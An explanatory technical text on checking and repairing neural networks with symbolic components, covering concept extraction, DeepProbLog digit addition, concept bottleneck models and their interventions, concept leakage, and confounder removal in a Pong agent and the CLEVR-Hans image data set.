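# Checking and repairing neural networks with symbolic reasoning

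## How a symbolic layer is joined to a neural network, and where errors can sit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Nobody writes its rules down, so when it makes a mistake there is no line of code to correct. In a symbolic program, a person writes rules about named things, such as "if there is a red light, stop", and can later read and change them. But before such a rule can be applied to a photograph, something has to determine whether the photograph shows a red light, and neural networks do that far better than hand-written code.

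Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term "neuro-symbolic AI" for systems that join a neural network to an explicit symbolic component, such as a solver or a set of logical rules. They also distinguish rules that constrain an answer from explanations reconstructed afterwards. A reconstructed explanation may be informative, but it does not correct errors by itself.

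### Reading a concept from a network

A neural network turns an input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. These numbers are the activations, and their pattern is the network's learned representation of the input. The activations have no labels, and a concept is a named property, such as "red light" or "wing colour", that someone reads off them. The symbolic layer is the set of explicit rules, constraints or program steps that takes such concepts, or the network's outputs, as its input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "concept" more widely, for any reusable unit of information. They point out that a network may hold some concepts that people have no word for, and rules written by people cannot mention these.

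The most direct way to get a concept is to train the network to output it. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as two functions, in which a bottleneck *g* turns the input *x* into concept values *c*, and a predictor *f* turns *c* into the answer *y*. Training it this way requires data labelled with the concepts. Researchers often use a set of roughly 12,000 bird photographs in 200 classes, annotated for 312 concepts such as "black beak".

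Without such labels, one can look for concepts the network has formed by itself. In an image network, the natural place to look is a filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran networks on images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and colours. For each filter, they kept only the regions with the top 0.5% of its activations. They then measured how much these regions overlapped with each labelled concept across the whole data set, dividing the area shared by both by the total area covered by either. A filter counted as a detector for a concept if the result exceeded 0.04.

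The bar for assigning a name is low, so the names are approximate. In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from the labelled images. When Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 filters of a layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. So how easily people can name a filter is separate from how useful it is to the network. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) reports a related doubt about whether a concept must be represented by one filter or can be represented by a weighted combination of several.

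In language models single neurons are often worse candidates, because many respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the usual explanation, superposition: the network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each one as a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a small extra network that takes an activation vector *h*, computes a much longer vector *z* in which almost all entries are zero, and rebuilds *h* from it:

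*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁),  *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in *z*, so each input is described by a few active features out of many. A person or another language model then names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

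These features are often easier to name than neurons, but they are not a fixed list of what the network contains. Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may never activate, and that two runs from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also miss cases it seems to cover. One that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead, and a rule built on the general feature would then fail on "short" as well. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced part of the difference between runs to a few extremely large activations that dominate the training. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. When they removed the dominant direction before training and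 added it back afterwards, the share of matching features among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

Sawant and Krejčí note that information can be present in a representation without any sign of how the network uses it, so finding a concept does not show that it affects the answer. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene by setting the concept or feature to a chosen value, letting the rest of the system recompute, and checking whether the answer changes. This question hardly arises in a concept bottleneck, because the predictor receives only the concepts.

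### A network that reads digits and a rule that adds them

A rule in logic programming has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. To apply rules forward, a program starts from known facts, adds the head of any rule whose conditions are met, and repeats until nothing new follows. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a burglar alarm as an example. One rule is that an earthquake sets off the alarm, and another is that a person calls if the alarm sounds and that person hears it. Given the facts "earthquake" and "Mary hears the alarm", the first rule adds "alarm", and the second then adds "Mary calls".

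The same paper contains a small system that has since become the standard illustration of the field. It takes two images of handwritten digits and returns their sum. A network with about 44,000 weights looks at each image and gives ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A fixed rule does the rest: the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows the digit *a*, Y shows the digit *b*, and Z = *a* + *b*. Because the readings are uncertain, the system adds up the probability of every pair of digits that would give a particular sum *s*:

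P(*s*) = Σ p₁(*a*) · p₂(*b*), over all pairs with *a* + *b* = *s*

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first a 0.9 chance of being 3 and 0.1 of being 8, and the second a 0.8 chance of being 5 and 0.2 of being 6. The sum is then 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 9 with probability 0.18, 13 with probability 0.08, and 14 with probability 0.02. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the probability of an answer is the total probability of all concept values that agree with it under the rules.

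The system was attractive because it needed no labels for individual digits. Manhaeve and colleagues trained it on pairs of images labelled only with the correct sum. The error in the sum passes back through the rule and adjusts the network's weights, so the network learns to read digits as a by-product. The system learned faster and ended more accurate than an ordinary network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the rules, it could also add three-digit numbers after training on single digits, at somewhat lower accuracy.

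Digit addition is a toy task, and Delvecchio and colleagues complain that the field relies too much on toy tasks designed to suit a new method. The task is weak for comparing methods, but it is very good for locating errors because one can list every possible reading of the two images.

### Three places for an error

If the network misreads the image of the 3 as an 8, the rule correctly adds 8 and 5, and the system returns 13.

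The rule may be wrong. An addition rule that omits the carry would turn a correctly read 7 and 5 into 2 instead of 12. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) offers a test for this, which is to give the rule the true digits and check whether it returns the right answer. Rules used in practice fail less obviously, for instance by being too strict.

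A symbol may also not mean what its name suggests. The addition rule does not connect the symbol "3" to the shape of a handwritten 3. That connection is the symbol's grounding, and here it exists only in what the network has learned. Bembenek and Murray call a system "output correct" on an input if the answer is right and "symbol correct" if the symbols are right as well. A system can be output correct without being symbol correct, since a network that reads the 3 and the 5 as two 4s still gets 8. A misreading is usually an error on a particular image, but a grounding failure can be the same wrong assignment every time and still produce the right answer on every training example.

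The remedy depends on which of these has happened. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) proposes an order of work for models that combine concepts into an answer. The first step is to check whether the concepts include a sound subset that is enough to reach the right answer. If they do, the next step is to correct how the model combines them. Otherwise, the concepts themselves need correcting, because changing how they are combined cannot supply what is missing.

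Grounding is the hardest of the three to check. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) name it as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required. They argue that symbols must have compatible meanings in the network and in the human specification, and that a usable format does not ensure this. For example, if a network receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events, the probability of both is 0.14. Forcing the network's output to lie between 0 and 1 puts it in the format of a probability, but the network could still return 0.5.

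A system may therefore provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user wanted. Marra and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of digit addition that has three images and no known sums. The only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always meets this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Proofs about the rule have the same limit. For example, the sum of two non-negative digits is provably at least as large as either of them. Bembenek and Murray point out that this holds for the digits on the paper only if the network has read them correctly; otherwise it holds only for the digits as perceived. If the network reads a 9 as a 1 and the other digit is correctly read as a 2, the theorem is still true, but the output is 3, which is smaller than the 9 on the paper. Misreading can also cause errors when the network is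 reused with a different rule. If subtraction replaces addition without retraining, a system that reads a 3 and a 5 correctly returns −2, while one that reads them as two 4s returns 0.

### Override and repair

Suppose the system reads a 3 as an 8 and returns 13 instead of 8. Someone who notices the error can replace the answer, set the first digit to 3 and rerun the addition rule (an intervention on a concept), edit the rule, or retrain the network to change its weights.

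An override changes an answer but leaves the network as it was. A repair changes the network, or the concepts it may use, so that the error should not recur. Replacing the answer and resetting the digit are both overrides. Editing a rule fixes the source of the error if the rule was wrong. Changing a correct rule to compensate for the network's misreading is an override, however many inputs it affects.

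An override can apply to more than one input. Steinmann and colleagues observe that users' corrections to concepts typically applied to one input and were then lost. They built a memory that stores each correction and applies it again when a similar input arrives, leaving the original network unchanged. They tested it on telling odd digits from even ones. On coloured digits, where the colours in the training data were misleading, the memory raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%, while retraining on the corrections raised it to 88.1%. On a data set with few examples of the digit 9, the memory did better than retraining, with 94.0% accuracy against 91.8%. Repairing the network is therefore not always better than overriding it, though the memory can only help with inputs that resemble a mistake it already holds.

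Changing the weights does not ensure that the error is gone, either. Bontempelli and colleagues imagine a classifier whose positive images contain either a green circle or a pink triangle. In the training data, these images also always contain a yellow square. The square is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but not in general. If a user penalises the classifier's first concept for responding to the square, the second concept can come to respond to it instead.

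Marra and colleagues similarly distinguish encouraging a system to comply with rules from enforcing compliance. A penalty during training changes the network but does not guarantee that it will comply on future inputs. A layer that can "check, restrict, repair, or reject" outputs can guarantee that they meet the formal specification. But all four operations act on the output rather than the network, so even "repair" is an override in the sense used above.

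Four questions therefore apply to any correction of this kind:

- Which errors could the symbolic layer detect?
- What did the correction change?
- Did it last on new inputs?
- What remained wrong underneath?

In ordinary use, the digit system's rule detects no errors, because any two digits have a sum. To detect one, the system needs an outside fact, such as the known total. If the total is 8, then 91 of the 100 possible pairs of readings conflict with it. The other nine pairs are consistent with it, but eight of them are wrong. When the system does find a conflict, it still has to choose among those nine. A total of 0 leaves only one pair, and a total of 9 leaves ten.

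Retraining on known totals changes the network's weights, and the improvement can carry over to new images. But the network may still map images to the wrong digits in a way that happens to produce the right totals. Bembenek and Murray show that for some rules, training on answers alone cannot rule out such a wrong grounding, whatever the network or training method, so someone has to look at the digits as well.

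## Correcting concepts by hand in concept bottleneck models

In the digit-addition system, a person wrote the rule and the network only had to read the digits. A concept bottleneck model learns both steps from data. The first step predicts a short list of named values, and the second uses them to produce the answer. A person can still correct the model by reading those values and overwriting them. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues were the first to study closely what happens when someone changes the values, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

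### From image to concepts to label

Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty for every neuron whose value differs from the annotation for its concept. The part of the network up to this layer is the bottleneck *g*, and the part after it is the predictor *f*. The model needs concept annotations only during training.

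There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, while *f* learns to predict the label from the annotated concept values. It receives *g*'s imperfect predictions only once the model is in use. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, so *f* can adapt to *g*'s usual errors. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

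*L*(label) + λ · Σⱼ *L*(concept *j*)

where each *L* measures an error and λ sets how much the concept errors count. With λ near zero, the model is in effect an ordinary network. With a very large λ, it approaches the sequential version.

For birds, *f* was a single linear layer, which scores each species by a weighted sum of the concept values. Suppose the score for "blackbird" is 3 × (black wing) + 1 × (yellow beak), and the score for "cardinal" is 3 × (red wing) + 1 × (crest). Given an image of a blackbird in evening light, the network outputs 0.3 for black wing, 0.7 for red wing, 0.9 for yellow beak and 0.1 for crest. Blackbird scores 1.8 and cardinal scores 2.2, so the model predicts "cardinal". An editor who sees that the wing is black sets black wing to 1 and red wing to 0. The scores become 3.9 and 0.1, and the prediction changes to "blackbird".

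This edit is an override, like resetting a digit in the addition system. The model also cannot detect the error. In this example, nothing in *f* marks a red-winged bird with a yellow beak as suspicious, so someone has to look at the picture to find the mistake.

Choosing what number to write in for a corrected concept can be difficult in practice. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, *f* receives raw scores instead of probabilities, and no particular raw score means "yes". They used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they rebuilt the joint model to work on probabilities, edits became more effective, but the error without any edits rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

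### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. The first contains 36,369 knee X-rays, and the model predicts the severity of arthritis in each on a scale from 0 to 3. It uses ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second is the set of bird photographs mentioned earlier, with 112 of its attributes as concepts.

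Without any edits, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The root mean square error was 0.418 grades for the sequential and joint models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network, which misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two bottleneck models.

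The bottleneck also gave some protection against a confounder, the image background. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had an error of 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears on several backgrounds during training and is less tied to any one of them. The concept predictions still depended somewhat on the background, since their average error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs.

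The intervention experiments replaced predicted concepts with true ones, a few at a time, and recomputed the label. The X-ray experiment corrected concepts in a fixed order determined on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird experiment corrected related attributes together, so that one edit corrected all the attributes for wing colour, for example. Accuracy also improved substantially for the independent and sequential models, but only after several groups had been corrected, partly because the groups were chosen at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

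The independent model gained the most from edits, although it was slightly worse without them. This is consistent with its training, since its predictor learned from true concept values, which are what an editor supplies, while the other predictors learned from *g*'s predictions.

In these experiments, a program made the corrections by looking up the data set's own concept labels, with no radiologist or birdwatcher involved. The X-ray labels came mostly from a single radiologist. For the birds, Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The "true" value for a bird photograph therefore depends on its species, which is what the model has to predict. Koh and colleagues corrected concepts only for the parts visible in each image, but they still call the bird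 results optimistic.

Some of the newest tests make the editor's task even easier. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system whose bottleneck is a written caption. The test used images from the 20 classes the system most often got wrong, adding the top-ranked concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs. But the editor must already know the correct class to choose that concept. The result shows that the classifier responds to concepts, but it is weak evidence of how much a person could help.

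*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example closer to real use. A model labelled a picture "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the picture showed no such sign. Setting that concept's activation to zero corrected the label. Anyone looking at the picture could have made this edit without knowing the correct label.

### Editors who can be wrong

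Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when ordinary people correct the concepts. They recruited 89 people online, showed each person two bird photographs, and asked about all 28 groups of attributes for each, collecting 4,984 answers. Participants could spread an answer over several options, for instance 70% "dagger-shaped beak" and 30% "pointed". The models had got about half of these images wrong.

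Most participants judged their own certainty reasonably well, but a few judged it very badly. They tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Sometimes they could not have known the answer because the bird's back or tail was out of view.

When Collins and colleagues fed these answers into the models as edits, some corrected a wrong label and others made a correct label wrong. Training the models on uncertain concept labels recovered some of the lost performance, but in their simulations, too much uncertainty in training also did harm. For older annotations marked "probably", the benefit of editing depended heavily on which probability they assigned to that word.

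Later user studies are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people's edits generally made the concept values more accurate. In most cases, though, the edits either failed to improve the models' final answers or made them worse, and the answers worsened further as people made more edits. The one notable improvement came when lay people worked with an inaccurate model. The study's explanation is that the models may use different concepts than people would to reach the same answer.

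*Measuring What Matters* (2026) separates the effect of the editor's quality from that of the model's design. It compares corrections by a perfect editor, an expert and a language model on a synthetic task about robots, where the true concepts are known exactly. Besides the standard concept bottleneck model, it tests concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, and a probabilistic variant. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

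| Editor and number of concepts corrected | Standard | Embedding | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 83.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Perfect editor, up to one | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.5 |
| Expert, up to one | 89.8 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Language model, up to one | 84.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Perfect editor, all | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.6 |
| Expert, all | 90.6 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Language model, all | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 |

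One correction to the standard model brings most of the available gain if the editor is perfect. When the expert makes the correction, the gain is about half as large, and the language model adds almost nothing. So experiments that use the data set's labels as the editor probably greatly overstate what people would achieve.

The model's design matters as much. Edits barely change the probabilistic model's answers, because it replaces an edited concept with a stored vector for "present" or "absent", and training has made the two vectors nearly identical. A fourth design, ECBM, fell from 86.9% to 83.4% when the perfect editor corrected a single concept.

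### How a correct edit can make the answer worse

The usual explanation for such failures is leakage, where a concept's output carries more information than the concept itself. Suppose two species both have black wings and differ only in beak shape, which is not on the list of concepts. Because joint training rewards the model for naming the right species, the network may learn to output 0.9 for "black wing" on the first species and 0.7 on the second, and the predictor learns to tell them apart by the difference. Both values count as "yes", so the concept seems perfectly accurate. If an editor confirms that the wing is black by setting the value to 1, the predictor labels a bird of the second species as the first, even though its original label was correct.

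The general cause, according to *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), is that the predictor has learned to rely on leaked information, which overwriting the concept necessarily destroys. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that leakage is more likely when the concepts do not fully determine the label. Passing on the missing information then helps the network predict the label.

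Koh and colleagues had already seen the effect in a joint model trained on the X-rays with λ = 0.01, which made the grade count far more than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Edits also failed to improve the accuracy of the joint bird model, which was trained with the same weight. They suspected that this was partly because percentiles stood in for "yes" and "no", and edits did help once the model worked on probabilities. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early critique using the same two data sets, warns that its results depend heavily on this weight.

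There are two simple ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model with the best predictor that anyone could build from the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 90% accuracy and the model reaches 94%, the extra four points must come from something other than the named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses edits to measure the damage due to leakage. It replaces all the model's concepts with the true ones, then measures how far the predictor's accuracy falls below that of a predictor of the same kind trained on true concepts from the start.

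According to the same paper, poor results from editing always indicate leakage in these models, but good results do not rule it out. The first claim seems too strong for nonstandard designs. The probabilistic model in *Measuring What Matters* responded poorly because editing hardly changed what the predictor received, not because of leakage.

Several remedies try to prevent leakage:

- Independent training removes the incentive, because the predictor learns only from true concept values. The price is somewhat lower accuracy when nobody edits.
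- Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 leaves no room for a difference such as 0.9 against 0.7. In the comparisons of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), these "hard" models began far behind and improved slowly when an editor corrected only a few concepts.
- The same paper proposes a penalty on the information that the concept values carry. With it, accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected.
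- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which paths the model may use from concepts to labels, so that it has to follow the intended relationships.
- *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) lets the predictor choose among a limited number of formulas, which limits how much information about the image can get past the concepts.

The last of these papers also tested edits on very noisy inputs, equal parts data and random noise. When the form of the predictor matched the real relationship between concepts and answer, supplying the true concepts restored its performance. The paper notes that models degrade significantly if they let other information from the input bypass the concepts. This is to be expected, since correcting a concept does not remove the noise from information that bypasses the concepts.

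*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage need not be prevented, because it does no harm if the information about each concept stays in its own place in the representation. The paper points out that several designs that permit leakage, including embedding models, respond to edits as well as or better than stricter ones. In the example above, the beak information would have to be stored where an edit to the wing does not overwrite it. Training can encourage this separation by simulating edits and heavily penalising wrong labels after them. The network could in principle copy a concept's information elsewhere, but keeping it in one place is easier to learn. An edit then replaces all the information about that concept and leaves the rest alone.

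The robot results give both sides a little support. The embedding model was more accurate than the standard one before any edits, but less accurate after a perfect editor had corrected one concept or all of them. When concept lists are incomplete, as most probably are, forbidding leakage sacrifices accuracy that the image could have provided. But a model that responds well to edits may still have concepts with unintended meanings, and a person who reads "black wing: 0.7" cannot tell that the number partly reflects the beak.

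### Storing an edit for the next image

Even a successful edit affects only one image. If the next blackbird's wing also looks red in the evening light, the editor has to correct it again, unless the model has a memory for edits like the one Steinmann and colleagues used. They used independently trained models because their method assumes that correcting a concept improves the answer.

The memory has two linked parts. When someone corrects the concepts predicted for an image, one part stores the image's encoding (the list of numbers entering the last layer of the bottleneck *g*) and the other stores the edit. For each new image, the system finds the stored encoding nearest to the new one. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the system applies the linked edit. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

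The threshold determines how widely the system reuses an edit. If it is too small, almost no images match anything in the memory, and if it is too large, the system applies edits to images that did not need them. Steinmann and colleagues look for the largest threshold at which reusing edits does not lower accuracy.

In their bird experiment, they stored simulated edits for a set of photographs, then tested the system on copies of them altered with blur, noise, blacked-out areas and changed colours. Overall accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the images that the memory recognised, it rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Retraining the network on the corrected images gave a higher overall accuracy, 74.7%. This is a fairly mild test of whether an edit carries over to new images, because every test image was an altered copy of one already corrected.

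In a harder test, a model trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits had to do the same with photographs of house numbers. The memory of stored edits raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 57.3%. The edits therefore helped with a new kind of image, but accuracy was still not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

The system can also use the memory to choose which images a person should check, since the model is likely to be wrong about an image whose encoding resembles those of several past mistakes. Steinmann and colleagues compared this with the common method of flagging the model's low-confidence answers. The two methods worked about equally well on ordinary data. On digits with misleading colours, the memory method ranked a random mistake above a random correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the confidence method. The memory method had access to a few examples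 without the misleading colour, and used them more effectively.

People can inspect the stored edits and delete a bad one, which is an advantage over retraining. But the system keeps applying a bad edit until someone deletes it, so a careless or malicious editor can do lasting damage. The edits also don't change the underlying model, so a model that relies on a misleading colour still relies on it.

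### Taking a concept away from a Pong agent

A more lasting correction is to change which concepts the model may use. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* with a program that plays Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the best possible score is 21. The program learned by reinforcement learning, trying moves and adjusting its behaviour according to the points it won and lost.

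The agent built by Delfosse and colleagues has a chain of bottlenecks. The first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances, and a small network uses these values to choose a move. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. They took the object positions from an existing tool instead of training a detector, so the experiment leaves out errors in reading the image.

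The agent played well, but its decision tree showed that, at the moment examined, it was unexpectedly choosing its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated (0.996), which made the paddle a confounder. The paddle may even have been a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

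To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's performance dropped to the level of random play, as did that of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. The usual diagnostic, which maps the image regions that matter to a network, had not revealed the problem in those networks because it highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed reasonable.

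Removing the opponent from the list of objects corrected the flaw, and the agent could then play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game, the agent scored 17.2 before the change and 17.5 after it (random play scored −20.7), so neither the flaw nor its removal could be detected from normal scores.

This repair required retraining. Delfosse and colleagues trained one agent with the full list and another with the corrected list, each for 20 million frames, which took about 7 hours 40 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes respectively. The opponent was not the only difference between the two, because the corrected list also lacked several other items they considered unimportant, such as colours. But the corrected agent could not learn to follow the opponent without the opponent's position among its inputs. A person could make this change only because the concept had a name, since they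 would have to work out what an unnamed feature does before switching it off.

They also tried a different correction, giving the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent's position either, even though it was still available to them.

Delfosse and colleagues call the flaw previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already noted that agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later found the same flaw in a separately written version of the game.

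Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest confirmation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered Pong so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make the game no harder. Five of the six kinds of deep learning agent scored far lower. One common type's score fell from 18 to −15 and another's from 19 to −15. The sixth, which uses a different network design, fell only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

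Blüml and colleagues tested agents on many such variations across 17 games. Agents with named objects and relations, like those Delfosse and colleagues built, lost the least performance, but the drop was still about 20% overall. Naming the concepts made one shortcut in Pong easy to find and remove, but it does not stop an agent from learning others.

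## Telling an image classifier to ignore a colour

The Pong agent could play without knowing where its opponent was, so deleting that concept did no harm. Deleting a concept is riskier when it misleads the model about one class but is needed to recognise another. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) studied an image classifier that used grey to recognise one class, while another class was defined partly by blue and yellow. They kept colour among the concepts and changed the training so that the classifier would stop relying on grey.

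The method is a form of explanatory interactive learning. In ordinary training, people supply only the right answers. Here, a person also marks what is wrong with an explanation of the model's prediction, and further training penalises the model for conflicting with those marks. This training tries to repair the network by changing its weights.

### Right object, wrong property

The usual explanation of an image classifier's decision is a heat map of the regions that influenced it, like the one that failed to reveal the flaw in the Pong networks. Heat maps work well when the confounder is in a separate part of the image. In one older data set, handwritten digits come with coloured spots in the corners, so a user can mark the corners as irrelevant.

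Stammer and colleagues first tested a confounder that lies on the object itself. They used handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in training but not in the test. A small network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. For example, it classified a 0 as a 9 when the 0 had the colour of the training 9s. The heat map highlighted the pixels of the 0, as it would for a correct classifier. Shape and colour occupy the same pixels, and a heat map has only one number for each place, so it cannot show whether the network used the shape of the 0 or its colour, and the user has nothing to mark as wrong.

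### Scenes with a planted confounder

For their main experiments, Stammer and colleagues built a data set called CLEVR-Hans. The second half of the name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The images are computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

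| Class | Objects that define it | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube can have any colour |
| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere can be metal or rubber |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | No confounder | No confounder |

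Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images contain the same confounders as the training images, so a model that relies on the confounders will do well on the validation images and worse on the test images.

CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with confounders. Some of the class rules involve positions or counting. For instance, one class has a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and in the training images the cyan object is always a cube.

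### A table of objects and a penalty

The model has two modules. The first turns the image into a table with a row for each object and columns for its shape, size, colour, material and position. It uses Slot Attention, a network design that divides the encoding of an image among a fixed number of "slots", so that each slot comes to represent one object. Stammer and colleagues trained this module on labelled scenes from the original CLEVR data set. The module keeps only the most likely colour for each object, so a grey cube's row has a 1 in the "grey" column and a 0 in the other seven colour columns.

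The second module, called the reasoning module, takes the table and predicts the class. It is another neural network, of a type whose output does not depend on the order of the rows. It contains no written rules and has to learn the class rules from examples, so it can learn "large grey cube" where the rule is "large cube".

The explanation is a second table of the same shape that gives an importance score for every entry. The score for entry *j* is

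IG*ⱼ*(*z*) = (*zⱼ* − *z̃ⱼ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(*z̃* + α(*z* − *z̃*)) / ∂*zⱼ* dα

Here *z* is the object table, *z̃* is a table of zeros, and *g* is the score of the predicted class. The calculation gradually raises all the entries from zero to their real values and adds up how strongly the class score responds to entry *j* along the way. The result might show that the entries for "large", "cube" and "grey" in the cube's row all mattered. A user can mark "grey" as wrong and leave "cube" alone.

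Feedback of this negative kind adds the following penalty to the ordinary training error:

λ · Σ*ᵢ* Σ*_d* ( *A_id* · ∂/∂*z_id* Σ*ₖ* log *y_ik* )²

*A_id* is 1 if the user has marked entry *d* of image *i* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that entry would change the sum of the log probabilities *y* that the model assigns to all classes *k*. If the model ignores the marked entry, the penalty is zero. The large cube in class 1 is grey in every training image, so relying on its colour adds little or nothing to the ordinary training error. The penalty discourages this reliance, and λ sets how strongly.

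Users can also give positive feedback by marking the entries that should matter. The penalty is then the squared difference between the user's marks and the model's importance scores.

### What the feedback changed

Stammer and colleagues compared their model with a plain image network. For visual feedback, they gave the plain network outlines of the relevant objects and penalised heat maps that did not match them. For symbolic feedback, they gave the object-based model positive feedback on its table. The figures are average percentage accuracies over five runs.

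| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Plain network, visual feedback | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Object-based model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Object-based model, symbolic feedback | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The plain network averaged 70.3% accuracy, but according to the appendix of *Right for the Right Concept*, it classified only 12% of the test scenes in class 1 correctly and assigned 71% to class 2. It was right on 97% and 100% of the scenes in the other two classes, so the metal sphere in class 2 caused few errors. Visual feedback moved the heat maps onto the right objects, but accuracy on class 1 stayed at 12%.

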